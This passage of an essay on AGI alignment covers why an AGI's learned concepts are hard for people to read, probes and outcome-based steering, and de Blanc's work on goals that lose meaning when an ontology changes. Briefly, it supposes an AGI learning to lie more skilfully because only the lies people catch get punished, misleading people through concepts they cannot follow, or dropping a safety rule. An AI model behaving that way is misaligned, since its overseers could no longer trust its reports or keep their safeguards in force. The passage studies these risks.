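3. The AGI would keep learning, so people might have to keep pausing it to study what had changed.
4. A less careful company could run its own AGIs at full speed in the meantime.

Only the first difficulty is mainly about the kind of concepts an AGI would have. The other three would remain even if every concept were as ordinary as that of a cup. If each entry took an hour to understand, a million entries would take one person about 500 working years. AI systems could do much of this reading, as they did with the Riemann proof, but people would then have to trust those systems. The third difficulty may be a little less severe than it sounds, because an AGI would probably revise its newest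 theories far more often than its concept of a table.

Byrnes also calls the claim that a brain-like AGI would be easier to read than a language model a "red herring", because the AGI's developers would face the same four difficulties even if it were true. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the comparison settles the matter. Still, a large enough advantage would help with the second difficulty, for example if reading each entry took a second instead of an hour.

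Byrnes illustrates how hard it would be to judge an AGI's thoughts directly by imagining someone who is given a list of all the connections in Magnus Carlsen's brain during a chess game and asked how well Carlsen is playing. A reader replied that nobody would need to do this. In Byrnes's theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem steer a person's behaviour without decoding the person's thoughts. Carlsen's hypothalamus doesn't process chess positions, but responds to simpler signals that other parts of the brain learn to predict, such as whether food is on the way. The reader suggested that people could steer an AGI in a similar way, by training it to predict outcomes they understand and care about, such as the future climate. Byrnes agreed and revised the passage. The reader also doubted that anyone could write a complete list of such outcomes.

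This is a good answer to the problem of unfamiliar concepts. Patients judge doctors by results they can understand, without following the doctors' reasoning. But people can only check a prediction once they know the outcome, which may be too late if the plan is dangerous. Training can also reward the wrong thing, because people can punish an AGI only for the lies they catch. Byrnes worries that this would teach it to lie more skilfully.

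Byrnes suggests training about 30,000 small predictors, one for each word in a dictionary, to show which familiar concepts an AGI's current thought involves. Like the probes used on AlphaZero, these would find only concepts that people already have. They might show that a plan involved money and hospitals but miss the new idea that connected them. They would also need retraining as the AGI's concepts changed.

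Del Rivo adds that unfamiliar concepts would make it easier for a system to mislead people. A modern physicist who took a bag of electronics to the year 500 would struggle to explain how they worked, and the audience couldn't tell an honest explanation from a false one.

### When a goal depends on an old concept

People who want an AGI to pursue a goal have to state it in terms of some concept. If the AGI later replaces that concept, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a world model contains. Suppose an engineer tells a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then learns quantum mechanics, it may no longer treat atoms as clearly defined objects, and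 it will need another way to tell whether it has succeeded.

de Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal, and tests it on a simple case. A machine believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ matches each new state to one or more old ones, the value of a new state s is

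U(φ(s)).

To find φ, which translates new states into old ones, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict as accurately as possible what the other would predict. When φ matches a new state to several old ones, it gives each a probability, and the machine can use these to average their values. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the new middle position was about equally likely to be either of the old middle two. The machine should therefore still go to the right-hand end.

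The example is easy because the ends look the same in both models. Kuhn's example of the planets would be harder. If a follower of Ptolemy had told a machine to photograph every planet, and the machine then accepted Copernicus's theory, it would have to decide whether the sun still counted as a planet and whether the Earth now did. Both models could predict the same lights in the sky, so the machine could not work out what the person wanted by matching the models' predictions more closely. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

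Del Rivo describes a more worrying case, in which an AGI has a safety rule about human beings and later decides that "human being" is not a real category. Wentworth gives a reason to think this would be unusual. When people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they concluded that trees are made of cells, not that trees don't exist. The concept of temperature also survived quantum mechanics, so even de Blanc's thermostat could probably keep its goal if its engineer had tied the goal to temperature itself rather than to one theory of it.

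Many of the things people care about are less well defined than temperature. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, at any height. When aeroplanes arrived, lawmakers had to decide whether landowners could forbid flights overhead, and they changed the law so that owners couldn't. They had to consider what ownership was for and how much people valued flying, because no fact about land or air could have settled the question.

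"Human flourishing" would be harder still. Byrnes thinks engineers might be able to make an AGI want it, but he doubts that a fixed version of the concept would be safe. No future would match it perfectly, and an AGI that looked for the closest match might stop society from ever changing again. If the AGI's other concepts kept changing, the fixed one might also come to refer to something else. Updating the concept would avoid some of these problems, but somebody would have to decide which updates were correct. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes. A brain-like AGI might reinterpret its values in much the same way, but people often disagree about the results.
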